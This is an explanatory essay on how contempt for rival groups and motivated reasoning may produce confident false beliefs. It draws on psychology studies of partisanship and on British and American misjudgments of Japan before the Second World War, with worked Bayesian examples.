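# Contempt for other groups, shared false beliefs and the feeling of being right

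## What is contempt for a group, and how could it distort belief?

Contempt for a group means looking down on its members as inferior and unlikely to improve, and tending to exclude or ignore them. Psychologists and political scientists study it alongside anger, hatred and dislike, partly because people who feel contempt for a rival group often hold false beliefs about it and feel sure of them. It is harder to establish whether contempt helps produce the false beliefs and the certainty.

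British officers in Singapore held a belief of this kind before Japan invaded Malaya in 1941. Many looked down on the Japanese and wrongly thought that their forces never operated by night and that they made poor mechanics, drivers and pilots. Colonel G. T. Wards, the British military attaché in Tokyo, had taken part in Japanese army exercises, and on a visit to Singapore he told the garrison that it faced "a first-class fighting machine". Two War Office pamphlets from 1940 supported his assessment. *‘Out-generalled, Outwitted, and Outfought’*, an essay published by the Australian Army's research centre, recounts that the commanding general, Major General Bond, summed up the talk by telling his officers that Wards was alarmist and far from the truth, and that British intelligence knew of every Japanese move. In fact, the Allies could not read the Japanese army's main code systematically until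 1944. Japanese forces took Malaya and Singapore in seventy days. Contempt was hardly the only reason, and the British official historian of the war blamed a chain of government decisions going back to 1919.

### What sets contempt apart

In social psychology, a person's in-group is the group they identify with, and an out-group is one they see as other or as a rival. Hostility is the general term for negative feeling toward an out-group, including contempt, anger, hatred and dislike.

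In *Contempt*, Fischer and Giner-Sorolla (2016) reviewed the psychological research and concluded that anger and contempt differ mainly in their appraisals, the judgments about a situation that go with an emotion. An angry person blames someone for an unfair act, thinks they could behave otherwise, and confronts them to get them to change. A contemptuous person may see the same wrong but attributes it to a bad character that will not respond to pressure. They see the other person as stupid, incompetent or immoral, and perhaps not even worth their attention. Angry and contemptuous people therefore have different aims. In a 2007 study by Fischer and Roseman, people who felt contempt more often ignored the other person, gossiped about them and shut them out, while people who felt anger criticized the other person directly and were more likely to have made up a few days later.

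Hatred and contempt both involve judging a person or group to be bad in essence. Fischer and Giner-Sorolla suggest that hatred calls for direct, aggressive action, while contempt calls for derogation and exclusion. They offer this distinction tentatively, because nobody had compared the two directly, and they leave open whether contempt leads to hatred or weakens it. Contempt is not always passive, however. In surveys about protest in Germany, Britain and India, Tausch and colleagues (2011) found that anger was associated with signing petitions, and contempt with more radical acts such as throwing stones and arson.

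In Fischer and Giner-Sorolla's model, people can come to feel contempt in several ways. Repeated offenses may convince them that the fault lies in the offender's character. Their anger may turn into contempt when it changes nothing. Or they may learn of a group's low reputation from others and despise members who have never done anything to them. This last route matters most for contempt toward whole groups, and it starts with a belief about the group.

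### Emotion, blend or sentiment

Psychologists disagree about what kind of state contempt is. Ekman and Friesen argued in 1986 that it is a basic emotion, a brief and universal reaction with its own facial expression. Students in ten cultures had matched translations of the word to a face with one lip corner tightened and raised. But when Haidt and Keltner showed that face to Americans in 1999, 35% called it contempt and 55% disgust. In a study by Wagner (2000), about 70% of observers chose "contempt" for a neutral face when the list of answers didn't include "none of these". The philosopher Jesse Prinz considers contempt a blend of anger and disgust. Others treat it as an attitude, a lasting evaluation on a scale from like to dislike.

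In *On the deep structure of social affect*, the anthropologists Gervais and Fessler (2016) reject all of these views. They point out that basic emotions are brief, whereas contempt lasts, often feels cold, and can grow over days as anger fades. The blend theory is hard to reconcile with a finding that feelings of superiority go with contempt but not with anger or disgust. And a scale from like to dislike cannot explain why someone meets a despised group with anger on one occasion and laughter on another. Gervais and Fessler instead revive an old term and treat contempt as a sentiment, a lasting representation of someone's worth that strengthens or weakens various emotions depending on the situation. Love is the standard example, since it can bring joy, anxiety, anger or guilt depending on what happens to the loved person. On their account, contempt is the absence of respect. It makes anger,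 disgust and mirth come more easily and weakens compassion, guilt and shame.

Fischer and Giner-Sorolla take a middle position. They count contempt as a distinct emotion that can also settle into a sentiment, but concede that no one had tested whether the two forms differ. The sentiment seems more relevant to beliefs about groups, because it needs no new offense and would be present whenever a member of the group spoke. It is probably also harder to create in a laboratory, because it may take years to form and an experimenter has only minutes.

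### What surveys measure instead

Most studies of hostility between groups concern Democrats and Republicans in the United States, and few measure contempt. Researchers usually measure affective polarization, the gap between a person's feelings toward their own party and toward the opposing party, using a feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They also use ratings of traits such as honesty, and questions about social distance, according to *Development and Validation of the Affective Polarization Scale*. A typical social-distance question is how troubled respondents would be if a relative married a supporter of the other party.

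The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, supply the best-known series. According to Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025), the average rating of the opposing party in live interviews fell from 48 in 1978 to 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024. People who fill in the questionnaire themselves go another six to eight degrees lower. (The wording changed along the way, from "Democrats" and "Republicans" to the two parties by name.)

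Affective polarization is a difference between two ratings, so a voter who gives their own party 90 and the other 50 scores 40, as does a voter who gives 50 and 10, though only the second dislikes either party. Bankert and Zingher (2026), in *Partisan Hearts, Polarized Minds?*, observe that scholars increasingly accept that strong attachment to a party need not bring hostility to its rival. Low ratings also don't measure contempt. Good Authority warns against reading hostility or hatred into thermometer scores at all, and adds that respondents may be picturing party leaders rather than ordinary voters. Dislike does correlate with stronger feelings. Bakker and Lelkes (2024), in *Putting the affect into affective polarisation*, cite surveys in which disliking the political out-group correlated with anger (0.52 in Britain, 0.34 in Norway), disgust (0.52 and 0.31) and fear (0.33 and 0.24), but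 none of these figures is for contempt.

In *Contempt of Congress*, Steiger, Reyna and colleagues (2019) asked American liberals and conservatives to rate separately how much contempt, anger, disgust and fear they felt toward members of Congress. Both groups felt more of these emotions toward the opposing side's politicians. The gap in contempt was wider among liberals than among conservatives in both studies, but the gaps in anger and disgust were wider among liberals only in the second, so contempt does not simply rise and fall with the other emotions. Republicans controlled Congress at the time, which may account for some of the difference between liberals and conservatives. One weakness of asking about contempt directly is that people rarely use the word. When Fehr and Russell (1984) asked participants to list as many emotions as they could in a minute, "anger" came up 149 times and "contempt"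 twice.

Open-ended questions let people describe a group in their own words. In the summer of 2021, Kiesel and Amlani (2025), in *Affective polarization in a word*, asked more than 1,300 Americans for one word to describe each party's voters. The most common answers were the political labels "liberal" and "conservative". After those, Democrats wrote "selfish", "stupid", "racist" and "hateful" about Republicans, and Republicans wrote "stupid", "socialists", "sheep" and "confused" about Democrats.

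### More stupid than evil

"Stupid" appears on both lists, although the columnist Charles Krauthammer held that conservatives think liberals are stupid and liberals think conservatives are evil. Hartman, Hester and Gray (2022) tested his claim in *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil*, using four studies with 1,660 Americans. Participants rated both sides from 1 to 7 on twelve negative descriptions. Six concerned unintelligence, including "illogical", "don't appreciate facts" and "can't be reasoned with", and six concerned immorality, including "have bad intentions" and "willing to harm others".

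| Study | Out-group: unintelligent | Out-group: immoral | In-group: unintelligent | In-group: immoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Liberals and conservatives in general | 4.44 | 3.67 | 2.75 | 2.46 |
| 2. How each side in North Carolina voted on six constitutional amendments | 4.18 | 3.19 | 2.34 | 1.88 |
| 3. Democrats and Republicans, representative sample | 4.35 | 3.98 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| 4. Democrats and Republicans, online sample | 4.87 | 4.18 | 2.33 | 2.16 |

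Both camps rated their opponents as more unintelligent than immoral every time. But ratings in the representative sample were far from uniform scorn. On a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with 4 in the middle, the average partisan leaned slightly toward calling the other side unintelligent and was neutral on whether it was immoral. Participants in the fourth study overestimated how much the two parties disdained each other.

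Polling evidence on this result is mixed. An earlier Pew poll found that 55% of Republicans and 47% of Democrats called the other side more immoral than the average American, while 36% and 38% called it more unintelligent. In an Axios poll that let people choose adjectives from a list, more chose "ignorant" than "evil". Hartman and colleagues suspect the problem is Pew's comparison with the "average American", which is unclear when about half the country belongs to the other side. All their own data come from Americans and predate the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021.

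They did not measure contempt either. Their ratings measure a judgment that is part of contempt, but not the feeling. But experiments tie contempt more closely to judgments of low competence than to any other judgment. When Ufkes and colleagues described an invented out-group to participants, the participants felt more contempt if the group seemed incompetent and more anger if it seemed cold. In *Dispositional Contempt*, Schriber, Chung and colleagues (2017) found that contempt-prone people reacted to film clips with contempt particularly when the person on screen showed little competence or power.

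People learn most facts from other people, so whether they consider someone stupid or evil affects what they believe. Someone who seems stupid means what they say, but their statements are weak evidence. Someone who seems evil may know the truth and hide it. In probability theory, how far a statement should move a listener depends on the chance that the speaker would make it if it were true, divided by the chance that they would make it if it were false. If a listener starts at even odds, and the speaker would make the statement 80% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false, the ratio is 4 and the listener should end up 80% sure. If the listener takes the speaker for a complete fool, the two chances are equal, the ratio is 1, and the listener stays at 50%. For a supposed liar, the ratio can drop below 1, which makes the statement evidence against itself. A listener can still learn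 from a supposed liar's damaging admission but not from a supposed fool's, so judging someone stupid lets the listener ignore more of what they say.

There is nothing wrong with this arithmetic as long as the speaker's record sets the ratio. The worry is that contempt sets it.

### From contempt to error to certainty

The hypothesis is that contempt leads people to discount the out-group's evidence, that this leaves their own errors uncorrected, and that people become more certain of beliefs that meet no serious challenge. Any of these steps could fail even if the others held.

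Contempt may lead people to discount evidence from the group they despise. Fischer and Giner-Sorolla suggest that it may simplify the world by making some groups "not worthy of detailed consideration". Bakker and Lelkes think that partisan animosity may steer people away from news outlets they associate with the other side and distort how they process the news that does reach them. They add that the evidence linking news choices with animosity is mostly correlational, and that either could influence the other. A proper test would vary contempt, keep the claim the same, and see whether the source's identity mattered more when contempt was higher. It would also have to separate contempt from motivated reasoning, which is reasoning shaped by a wish to reach a particular conclusion, because a contemptuous person might ignore opponents even on questions where they have no preferred answer. People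 can also discount evidence about the out-group that comes from their own side, as Bond did when he dismissed a report by Wards, a British colonel, on what Japanese soldiers could do.

People who discount an out-group's evidence are led into error only when that evidence is right and nobody they trust has already supplied it. A partisan who dismisses a false rumor from the other side is better informed for doing so. Researchers can therefore test whether discounting leads to error only on questions with known answers, and they need to include some that the out-group gets wrong.

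Someone who takes no objection seriously might grow more certain simply because they have fewer reasons to doubt. Contempt might also raise certainty directly. Fischer and Giner-Sorolla suggest that a lasting sentiment against another group can reinforce moral certainty and a sense of superiority, though they admit that direct proof of a boost to the contemptuous person's self-esteem "remains elusive". The bias blind spot, the tendency to judge oneself less biased than other people, would also raise certainty. A study has to show that confidence exceeds accuracy, because a confident person may be right.

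### Other ways to get the same pattern

When contempt and a false belief occur together, the false belief may have come first. Hartman and colleagues draw on the theory of naive realism, which holds that people take their own view of the world to be objective and so assume that anyone who disagrees is missing something. A person with a false belief will then see well-informed opponents as ignorant, which can lead to contempt. Belief also comes first in Fischer and Giner-Sorolla's account of how reputation leads to contempt, because the belief that a group has low worth produces the feeling. The officers in Singapore may have despised the Japanese partly because they thought the Japanese could not fly planes.

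A third factor could also produce both contempt and false belief. Schriber and colleagues treat proneness to contempt as a personality trait and found that it correlated with narcissism, disagreeableness and racism. Any of these might make a person slow to accept correction as well as quick to look down on others. A newspaper that printed insults and falsehoods about the same group would also create a correlation between contempt and false belief among its readers, even if neither caused the other.

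American misjudgments of Japan show how hard such factors are to rule out. Northridge's *Pearl Harbor*, an essay that the CIA declassified in 1993, recalls a widespread belief that Japanese eyesight was too poor for flying or bombing, although foreign observers in China had seen the Japanese army's air force in action and been impressed by its power. The historian John Dower blamed contempt for such errors. *Blinded by the Rising Sun?* (Pyke, 2016), a thesis on American intelligence reports, puts more weight on Japanese secrecy. In the 1920s Japan let American attachés tour its aircraft factories and air stations, and their reports were accurate, including the low marks they gave Japanese airmen and the observation that Japan copied foreign designs. After the war in China began in 1937, Japan withheld this kind of information, and the attachés kept repeating the old judgments when they were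 no longer true. Their estimates of Japanese industry and strategy stayed accurate, but this is limited evidence against Dower's view, because those estimates were also unflattering. They correctly held that Japan could not sustain a long war. Pyke also says that secrecy made the Americans fall back on preconceived notions, so prejudice may have filled the gap in their information.

Secrecy explains much less in Singapore, where Wards had watched the Japanese army from the inside and reported what he saw. Concern for morale might explain more. Percival, who held Bond's post when the invasion came, admitted that he had put off fortifying the island because he thought building defenses was bad for morale. A general with that concern could dismiss an alarming talk without despising anyone.

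## How does wanting a conclusion change reasoning?

A general who hopes his garrison is safe has a directional goal, meaning he wants to reach a particular conclusion. To the extent that he only wants to know whether it is safe, he has an accuracy goal, meaning he wants to reach the correct conclusion. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that both goals affect which memories, beliefs and rules of inference people use. People with an accuracy goal use the ones they consider most appropriate, while people with a directional goal use the ones most likely to give them the answer they want.

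Kunda argued that people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade "a dispassionate observer", and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. This means they can't believe whatever they like, but they usually find some support when they search their memory for it. They don't notice that they have recalled only part of what they know, or that they might have built an equally good case for the opposite conclusion.

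Some of the evidence concerns memory. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong (1990) led students to see either introversion or extraversion as desirable and asked them to recall their own behavior. Students who thought introversion desirable recalled more episodes of introverted behavior, and recalled them sooner. In a related experiment, extraverts and introverts both shifted their descriptions of themselves toward the desirable trait, but extraverts still described themselves as much more extraverted than introverts did.

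In Klein and Kunda (1989), participants expected to play a history quiz as either the partner or the opponent of a man who had just given a perfect sample performance. Future opponents rated him as less able than future partners did. They also thought that luck mattered more in the quiz and that the average student was better at it, both of which made his performance less impressive. They still rated him above average. The experimenters assigned the roles at random, so the two groups should not have differed in what they already knew. Participants also did not need to feel contempt for the man to rate him lower.

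Wanting to be accurate often makes people reason better. In experiments that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgments relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. Tetlock found that this happened only if they knew they would have to justify their judgments before they saw the evidence. But Kunda suspected that people who want a particular conclusion and also want to be accurate may end up more biased, because thinking harder helps them build a better case for it. Nobody had seriously tested this when she wrote.

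### Four classic studies

In November 1951 Princeton beat Dartmouth in a rough game of American football. Princeton's star broke his nose and a Dartmouth player broke his leg. Each college's student newspaper blamed the other side, and Princeton's added that the Dartmouth psychology was "not rational itself". A week later Hastorf and Cantril surveyed 163 Dartmouth and 161 Princeton students for *They Saw a Game* (1954). Of the Princeton students, 86% said Dartmouth had started the rough play. Only 36% of the Dartmouth students agreed, and 53% said both teams had.

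Hastorf and Cantril then showed a film of the game to 48 Dartmouth and 49 Princeton students and asked them to mark every infraction they saw. Both groups counted just over four by Princeton, on average. Dartmouth students counted 4.3 by Dartmouth, while Princeton students counted 9.8 by Dartmouth. One Dartmouth alumnus who watched the film saw so few infractions that he sent a telegram asking for the part he thought was missing.

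The counts show that the groups disagreed, but not which of them was biased, because Hastorf and Cantril had no neutral viewers. The referees had penalized Dartmouth 70 yards and Princeton 25, which is closer to the Princeton students' version. The viewers also watched the film after a long public quarrel about the game, so they may have known what to look for. Boon and Davies (1996), in *Extra-stimulus influences on eyewitness perception and recall*, updated the study with procedures meant to rule out deliberate bias. Their viewers still favored their preferred teams, seemed unaware of doing so, and gave reasons that supported their slanted judgments.

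In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of capital punishment from a survey of 151 Stanford students. Each participant read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighboring states. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so that neither side always had the better method. Participants rated how convincing each study was on a scale from −8 to 8.

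| Participants | Study finding deterrence | Study finding no deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of capital punishment | 1.4 | −1.8 |
| Opponents of capital punishment | −2.1 | 0.1 |

After reading both studies, supporters of capital punishment said they had moved 1.5 points further in favor of it, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it. The same mixed evidence had apparently made the two groups disagree more, an effect called attitude polarization.

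The unequal ratings have held up better than the polarization. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure online with 118 people and got much the same results. But they argue that the original design could not show how the evidence affected attitudes, because every participant read the same mixture. When they randomly varied which evidence people saw, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. They also report that earlier replications found no polarization when researchers measured attitudes before and after, instead of asking people how much their attitudes had changed. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that polarization happens, but infrequently.

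The original data also contain a hint of this. When participants had seen only each study's result, both camps moved toward it, even if it counted against their view. They divided after reading the details, the criticisms and the replies. Kunda took this as a sign that people refute unwelcome evidence if they can and otherwise accept it.

People can also bias a conclusion by choosing when to stop looking for evidence. In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez told volunteers they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, a Decision Science News post, quotes the psychologist Dan Gilbert's description of the experiment. The volunteers put saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some were told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they were healthy.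 The strip was ordinary paper and never changed color. Volunteers hoping for green waited much longer before deciding the test was over.

In another of Ditto and Lopez's experiments, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him, most of it unflattering. Those who liked him kept turning over cards, looking for something nice to say. Those who disliked him, in Gilbert's words as quoted by Decision Science News, "turned over a few cards, shrugged and called it a day". Of the classic studies, this one comes closest to contempt, although the participants disliked one person rather than a group.

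Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, looked for all of these habits in people reading real political arguments. They ran two experiments on affirmative action and gun control, with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University. They repeatedly told the students to be fair and warned them that they would have to explain the issue to others. In one task, students could open eight of sixteen hidden arguments, knowing only which organization each came from. The third of students who scored highest on a political knowledge quiz chose like-minded organizations 70 to 75% of the time. Among them, opponents of gun control typically opened six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side.

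In the other task, everyone rated the strength of four arguments for a policy and four against it. Knowledgeable students and those with strong feelings rated the arguments for their own side as stronger. Students who knew little or cared little mostly showed a weaker bias or none. On average, students spent only a second or two longer on opposing arguments, but knowledgeable or strongly committed students spent four to seven seconds longer, or 25 to 50%. When Taber and Lodge asked the second group of students to list their thoughts, nearly all their thoughts about opposing arguments were attacks on those arguments.

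These students did polarize, as measured before and after they rated the arguments. The most knowledgeable third became 27% more extreme on affirmative action. Students who had treated the two sides most unequally polarized, while the most even-handed did not. But Taber and Lodge measured knowledge and commitment without manipulating either, so prior knowledge could account for some of the bias. They also had no randomly assigned comparison group that read different arguments, so Guess and Coppock's criticism applies to their study.

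### How honest checking can mislead

People who try to be fair could still reach slanted conclusions by examining some arguments more closely than others. Edwards and Smith (1996) credit Lord, Ross and Lepper with suggesting that people take arguments that fit their beliefs at face value and closely examine those that don't.

Suppose someone reads ten studies that support their side and ten equally good studies that oppose it. Each time they check a study's sample, controls or statistics, they have a 20% chance of finding a real flaw, and they reject any study in which they find one. They check each supporting study once, so they reject two of the ten. They check each opposing study up to three times. If the checks are independent, an opposing study has a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of passing all three, so they reject about five of the ten. That leaves them with eight studies on their side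 and about five on the other.

If each surviving study multiplies the odds of its own conclusion by 1.5, the three extra studies move a reader from even odds to about 3.4 to 1. The reader is then 77% sure of a conclusion on which the full evidence is evenly divided.

Every flaw the reader found was real, and Kunda's dispassionate observer would agree with their reasons for each rejection. Their mistake was to miss flaws on their own side because they never looked for them, and an observer could detect this only by knowing how often they had checked each study. Checking three times is fine in itself. If the reader had checked all twenty studies three times, about five would have survived on each side and the odds would have stayed even.

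If reading time reflects scrutiny, the example exaggerates what Taber and Lodge observed. Their most partisan readers spent at most about 50% longer on unwelcome arguments, not three times as long. A reader who checked half of the unwelcome studies once and the other half twice would reject 28% of them instead of 20%. This bias is modest for one batch of studies, but it could add up over years of reading the news.

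### What people are after

A Dartmouth student might have overlooked his team's fouls to keep a good opinion of himself, to stay on good terms with his friends, or to avoid an unpleasant feeling. The football study cannot separate these motives, but other experiments can to some extent.

If people are protecting their self-image, they should need to do so less when they can feel good about themselves in another way. Kunda cites evidence for this from studies in which people publicly argue against their own views. They often shift their attitudes to match what they said, but Steele and Liu (1983) found that they didn't when they had another way to boost their self-image. In *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, by Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000), participants who affirmed a source of self-worth unrelated to their politics were more easily persuaded by evidence against their views on capital punishment.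 The researchers concluded that people resist such evidence partly because they want to maintain their identity.

Wanting to keep one's standing in a group is a different motive from wanting to defend a belief, even if both often lead to the same conclusion. Agrawal and Maheswaran (2005), in *Motivated Reasoning in Outcome-Bias Effects*, distinguish people who want to defend their existing beliefs from people who want to meet others' expectations. If a group changes its mind, a person guarding their standing should follow it, while a person defending the old belief should keep it. Standing can't be the only motive, because the volunteers watching Ditto and Lopez's test strip were worried about their health, and no group had a view on what color it should turn.

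Many political scientists have favored the third possibility, that people reject unwelcome facts to avoid feeling bad. Older experiments gave this view some support. For example, Cooper, Zanna and Taves (1978) found that people who had taken a tranquilizer did not change their attitudes to fit what they had just said or done. But three surveys of more than 4,100 Danish voters by Filip Kiil of the Copenhagen Business School count against this explanation, at least for political facts (described in Petrova, 2026, *New research challenges a major theory about political bias*). Kiil reasoned that people who are good at emotional acceptance, or noticing unpleasant feelings without trying to escape them, should have less need to reject an uncomfortable fact.

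In the first survey, voters judged factual claims about immigration, half attributed to left-wing politicians and half to right-wing ones. They were about 31 percentage points more likely to believe a claim that suited their politics than one that did not. Voters who habitually accepted their negative feelings were no more likely than others to believe the unwelcome claims.

The second survey included an experiment. Kiil used only true claims and attributed them to Statistics Denmark, the official statistics agency, so that voters had less reason to distrust the source. Half of the voters first listened to a recorded exercise in emotional acceptance, while the rest heard a recording meant to let their minds wander. The exercise led voters to report being more accepting of their feelings, but it did not make them more likely to believe facts that contradicted their position.

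In the third survey Kiil randomly varied whether the claims came from politicians or from neutral experts. Emotional acceptance did not shrink the partisan gap with either source. He also asked about cognitive reappraisal, the habit of rethinking a stressful situation to make it less upsetting. People with this habit had a slightly smaller partisan gap, although the theory he was testing implies that they should be especially good at explaining facts away.

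All three surveys concerned one issue in one country, and only the second included an attempt to change how people handled their feelings. A voter could also accept an unwelcome fact but decide that it didn't matter, and answers to a question about belief wouldn't show this. Still, the results weaken the argument that partisans reject facts mainly to avoid distress.

Feelings could bias people's reasoning even when people aren't trying to manage those feelings. Taber and Lodge think that a liking or dislike for a politician comes to mind automatically, before people recall who the politician is, and influences the reasoning that follows. If so, someone could accept their discomfort completely and still be biased by that first feeling. This explanation would also fit contempt better than one based on escaping discomfort, because contempt often feels cold and a person who despises the speaker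 may feel no discomfort. Hostility toward a whole group has not yet been shown to work this way.

### When the evidence is too plain

If people need a case that a neutral observer would accept, they should become less sure of the conclusion they want when they can't find one. Sports fans seem to behave this way. Gilovich (1983) found that fans of a losing team kept their faith in it when someone reminded them of a fluke that might have decided the game. They lost some of that faith when they had no fluke to blame.

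*Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?* (Onishi, 2026) studies how a video about the Partygate scandal, over gatherings at British government offices during COVID-19 lockdowns, affected voters' views. The study was possible because the video came out unexpectedly during a nationally representative survey. After the release, even supporters of the governing party gave the government lower marks for its handling of the pandemic, felt less favorable toward their party, and were less likely to say they would vote for it. Independents reacted the same way.

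Supporters of the opposing party showed little change, probably because they expected the worst and their ratings were already too low to fall much further. The survey therefore can't show whether they judged the video more fairly than the government's own voters did. Onishi argues that partisans give up motivated reasoning when the evidence clearly shows both serious misconduct and which party is responsible. Most political disputes leave more room for motivated reasoning. Voters arguing about the effects of immigration or gun control, for example, can nearly always find a real flaw in a study they dislike.

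## Do rival groups disagree about facts because of motives or prior knowledge?

People who look for flaws in a study they dislike may be protecting what they want to believe, but they may also have good reason to doubt the study. Someone who has read twenty studies finding that a policy works should check a twenty-first that finds it doesn't more carefully, even if they have no stake in the answer.

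In *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, Druckman and McGrath (2018) argue that much of the evidence for motivated reasoning in Americans' disagreements about climate change can be explained equally well if people want to be accurate but differ in which evidence they find credible. They conclude that motivated reasoning is hard to identify, not that it is rare.

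Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, trace the difficulty of separating motives from prior knowledge to two common experimental designs. Some researchers describe the same study to everyone but switch its result, much as Lord, Ross and Lepper did with the death penalty. Others keep the information the same and switch the party that endorses it. In both designs, researchers assign people at random, which normally lets them attribute any difference in answers to what they varied. But switching the result also changes how well the study fits a reader's existing beliefs, and switching the endorsement changes how much the reader trusts the source. Either change could affect the judgment of a reader who wanted only the truth.

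### How unbiased people come to distrust different sources

Suppose Ann thinks it 80% likely that a gun law reduced crime, and Ben thinks it 20% likely. Both read a report from a research institute they have never heard of. The institute is either careful, in which case its reports are always right, or careless, in which case they are right half the time, by chance. Ann and Ben both start out thinking the two possibilities are equally likely. The report finds that the law reduced crime.

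Bayes' rule, the formula behind the earlier arithmetic about fools and liars, weighs each possibility by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true. A careful institute would report a reduction only if there had been one, so the chance of this report from a careful institute is p, the reader's own prior probability that the law worked. From a careless institute the chance is ½. Since the two kinds of institute were equally likely to begin with, the probability that this one is careful is now

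p / (p + ½)

This is 0.8 / 1.3, or 62%, for Ann and 0.2 / 0.7, or 29%, for Ben. They began with the same opinion of the institute, read the same report and had no preference for either answer, yet Ann now thinks the institute is probably careful and Ben thinks it is probably careless.

The report should also make both Ann and Ben more confident that the law works. It had a 75% chance of appearing if the law worked and a 25% chance if it didn't, so both should triple their odds. Ann goes from 80% to 92% and Ben from 20% to 43%. Their opinions of the source move apart, as ratings of the death penalty studies did, but their beliefs about the law both move toward the evidence, as the beliefs of Guess and Coppock's participants did. This simple form of the objection explains unequal ratings better than it explains polarization, although more elaborate models do produce polarization among people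 who care only about accuracy.

The difference in trust carries over to other subjects. If the institute next reports on a question where Ann and Ben both start at even odds, Ann should end up 81% sure of its answer and Ben only 64%. After some years of this, each of them could trust a different set of institutes and think the other gullible. The same calculation applies when the source is a rival party. A person can form a low opinion of the party's judgment without any ill will, because the party keeps asserting things the person thinks are false.

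However, the 80% and the 20% do not come from Bayes' rule, and Ann may have reached hers by wishful thinking. The legal scholar Dan Kahan makes this reply in a passage that Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) quote in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*. He argues that people's wish to hold beliefs that suit their identity can shape both what they already believe and how they weigh new evidence. Prior beliefs would then predict how people judge a study even though the motive shaped both the beliefs and the judgment. Researchers who ignore prior beliefs may mistake ordinary inference for motivated reasoning, but adjusting for those beliefs may remove part of the effect the researchers are looking for.

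### Skin cream and gun control

Kahan's theory of identity-protective cognition holds that people assess evidence in ways that protect their place in the groups that matter to them. These groups need not be political parties. In a post on politically motivated reasoning for the Cultural Cognition Project, which studies how values affect beliefs about risk, he doubted that many people define themselves by ideology, since "only very odd people spend a lot of time thinking about politics". He thinks people are attached to those around them, who tend to share values with some political significance. Party or ideology is, in his view, a rough indicator of these attachments.

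The best-known evidence for the theory comes from an experiment on numeracy, or skill with numbers, that Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic published in 2017. Participants saw the results of an invented study of cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, give the numbers:

| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
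|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

In this table, crime increased in 75% of the cities with a ban (223 of 298) and 84% of the cities without one (107 of 128), so the ban goes with less crime. People who compare only the counts, 223 and 107, can easily conclude that bans make crime worse, because they overlook that more cities had a ban. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which reversed the right answer. Still others saw them as the results of a trial of a skin cream for rashes.

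The experiment avoids part of the Bayesian objection, because Kahan and colleagues asked what the table showed, not whether gun bans work. Prior beliefs could still affect the answers, since a person who isn't sure of their arithmetic may guess the answer they already thought likely, or may recheck their work only when the result surprises them.

More numerate participants did better when the table was about skin cream, but when it was about gun control, they did better only if the right answer suited their politics. Highly numerate liberals and conservatives therefore disagreed about the table more than less numerate ones did. Kahan and colleagues called this motivated numeracy. It resembles Taber and Lodge's finding that knowledgeable students were the most one-sided in judging political arguments. Motivated numeracy implies, discouragingly, that teaching people to reason would give them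 better tools for defending their side.

The result has not held up well. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) count one successful independent replication, in Australia, compared with six papers that failed to replicate the result and three with mixed results. Kahan and Peters had objected that failed replications relied on small samples of people who were easy to recruit. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a nationally representative panel of 2,355 Americans, about twice the original sample size, after checking with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable. They kept the numbers used in the original study and assigned each person to one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

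People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. More numerate people were also more accurate, by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, the original topic, an answer that suited people's politics raised accuracy by 19 points among the less numerate half and by 2 points among the more numerate half, though the difference between the halves could be due to chance.

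Stagnaro and colleagues also asked people beforehand what they believed about the topic of the table. People did about 6 points better when the right answer matched that belief. Adjusting for this reduced the advantage of a politically welcome answer only from 9.3 points to 8.1. The remaining advantage is better evidence of a motive than the unadjusted one, but it is not conclusive, because a short question about a policy is unlikely to capture everything a person thinks they know about it.

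Yu and Opfer's results give more weight to prior belief. They showed 1,000 American adults either a table or the same data drawn as shaded lines. With the table, only 43% answered correctly, which is worse than guessing, presumably because so many took the tempting shortcut. With the lines, 56% answered correctly. Numeracy did not widen the gap between liberals and conservatives. But in an unplanned analysis, Yu and Opfer replaced politics with each person's opinion of gun control or the skin cream, given before they saw any data. In this analysis, numeracy helped people more when the data agreed with their opinion, for both the skin cream and gun control.

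No party has a position on skin cream, so identity can hardly explain people's answers about it. Many participants still had an opinion, and 57% leaned toward thinking that the cream would make a rash worse. Politics was also a poor guide to opinions on guns in this sample, since the correlation between being conservative and believing that gun control increases crime was only 0.24. The analysis is hard to interpret, though, because people were right about the skin cream 37% of the time when the data supported their opinion and 61% of the time when the data contradicted it. Neither a wish to be right nor reliance on prior belief would predict that.

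Maguire and colleagues found no effect of politics when they used similar tables about COVID-19. In the last days of October 2020, just before a presidential election, they gave Americans invented data on masks, lockdowns, vaccine side effects or the drug hydroxychloroquine, which President Trump had promoted. In their main comparison of 1,114 people, Democrats and Republicans read every table roughly equally well, whichever conclusion the data supported. Numeracy did not change this result.

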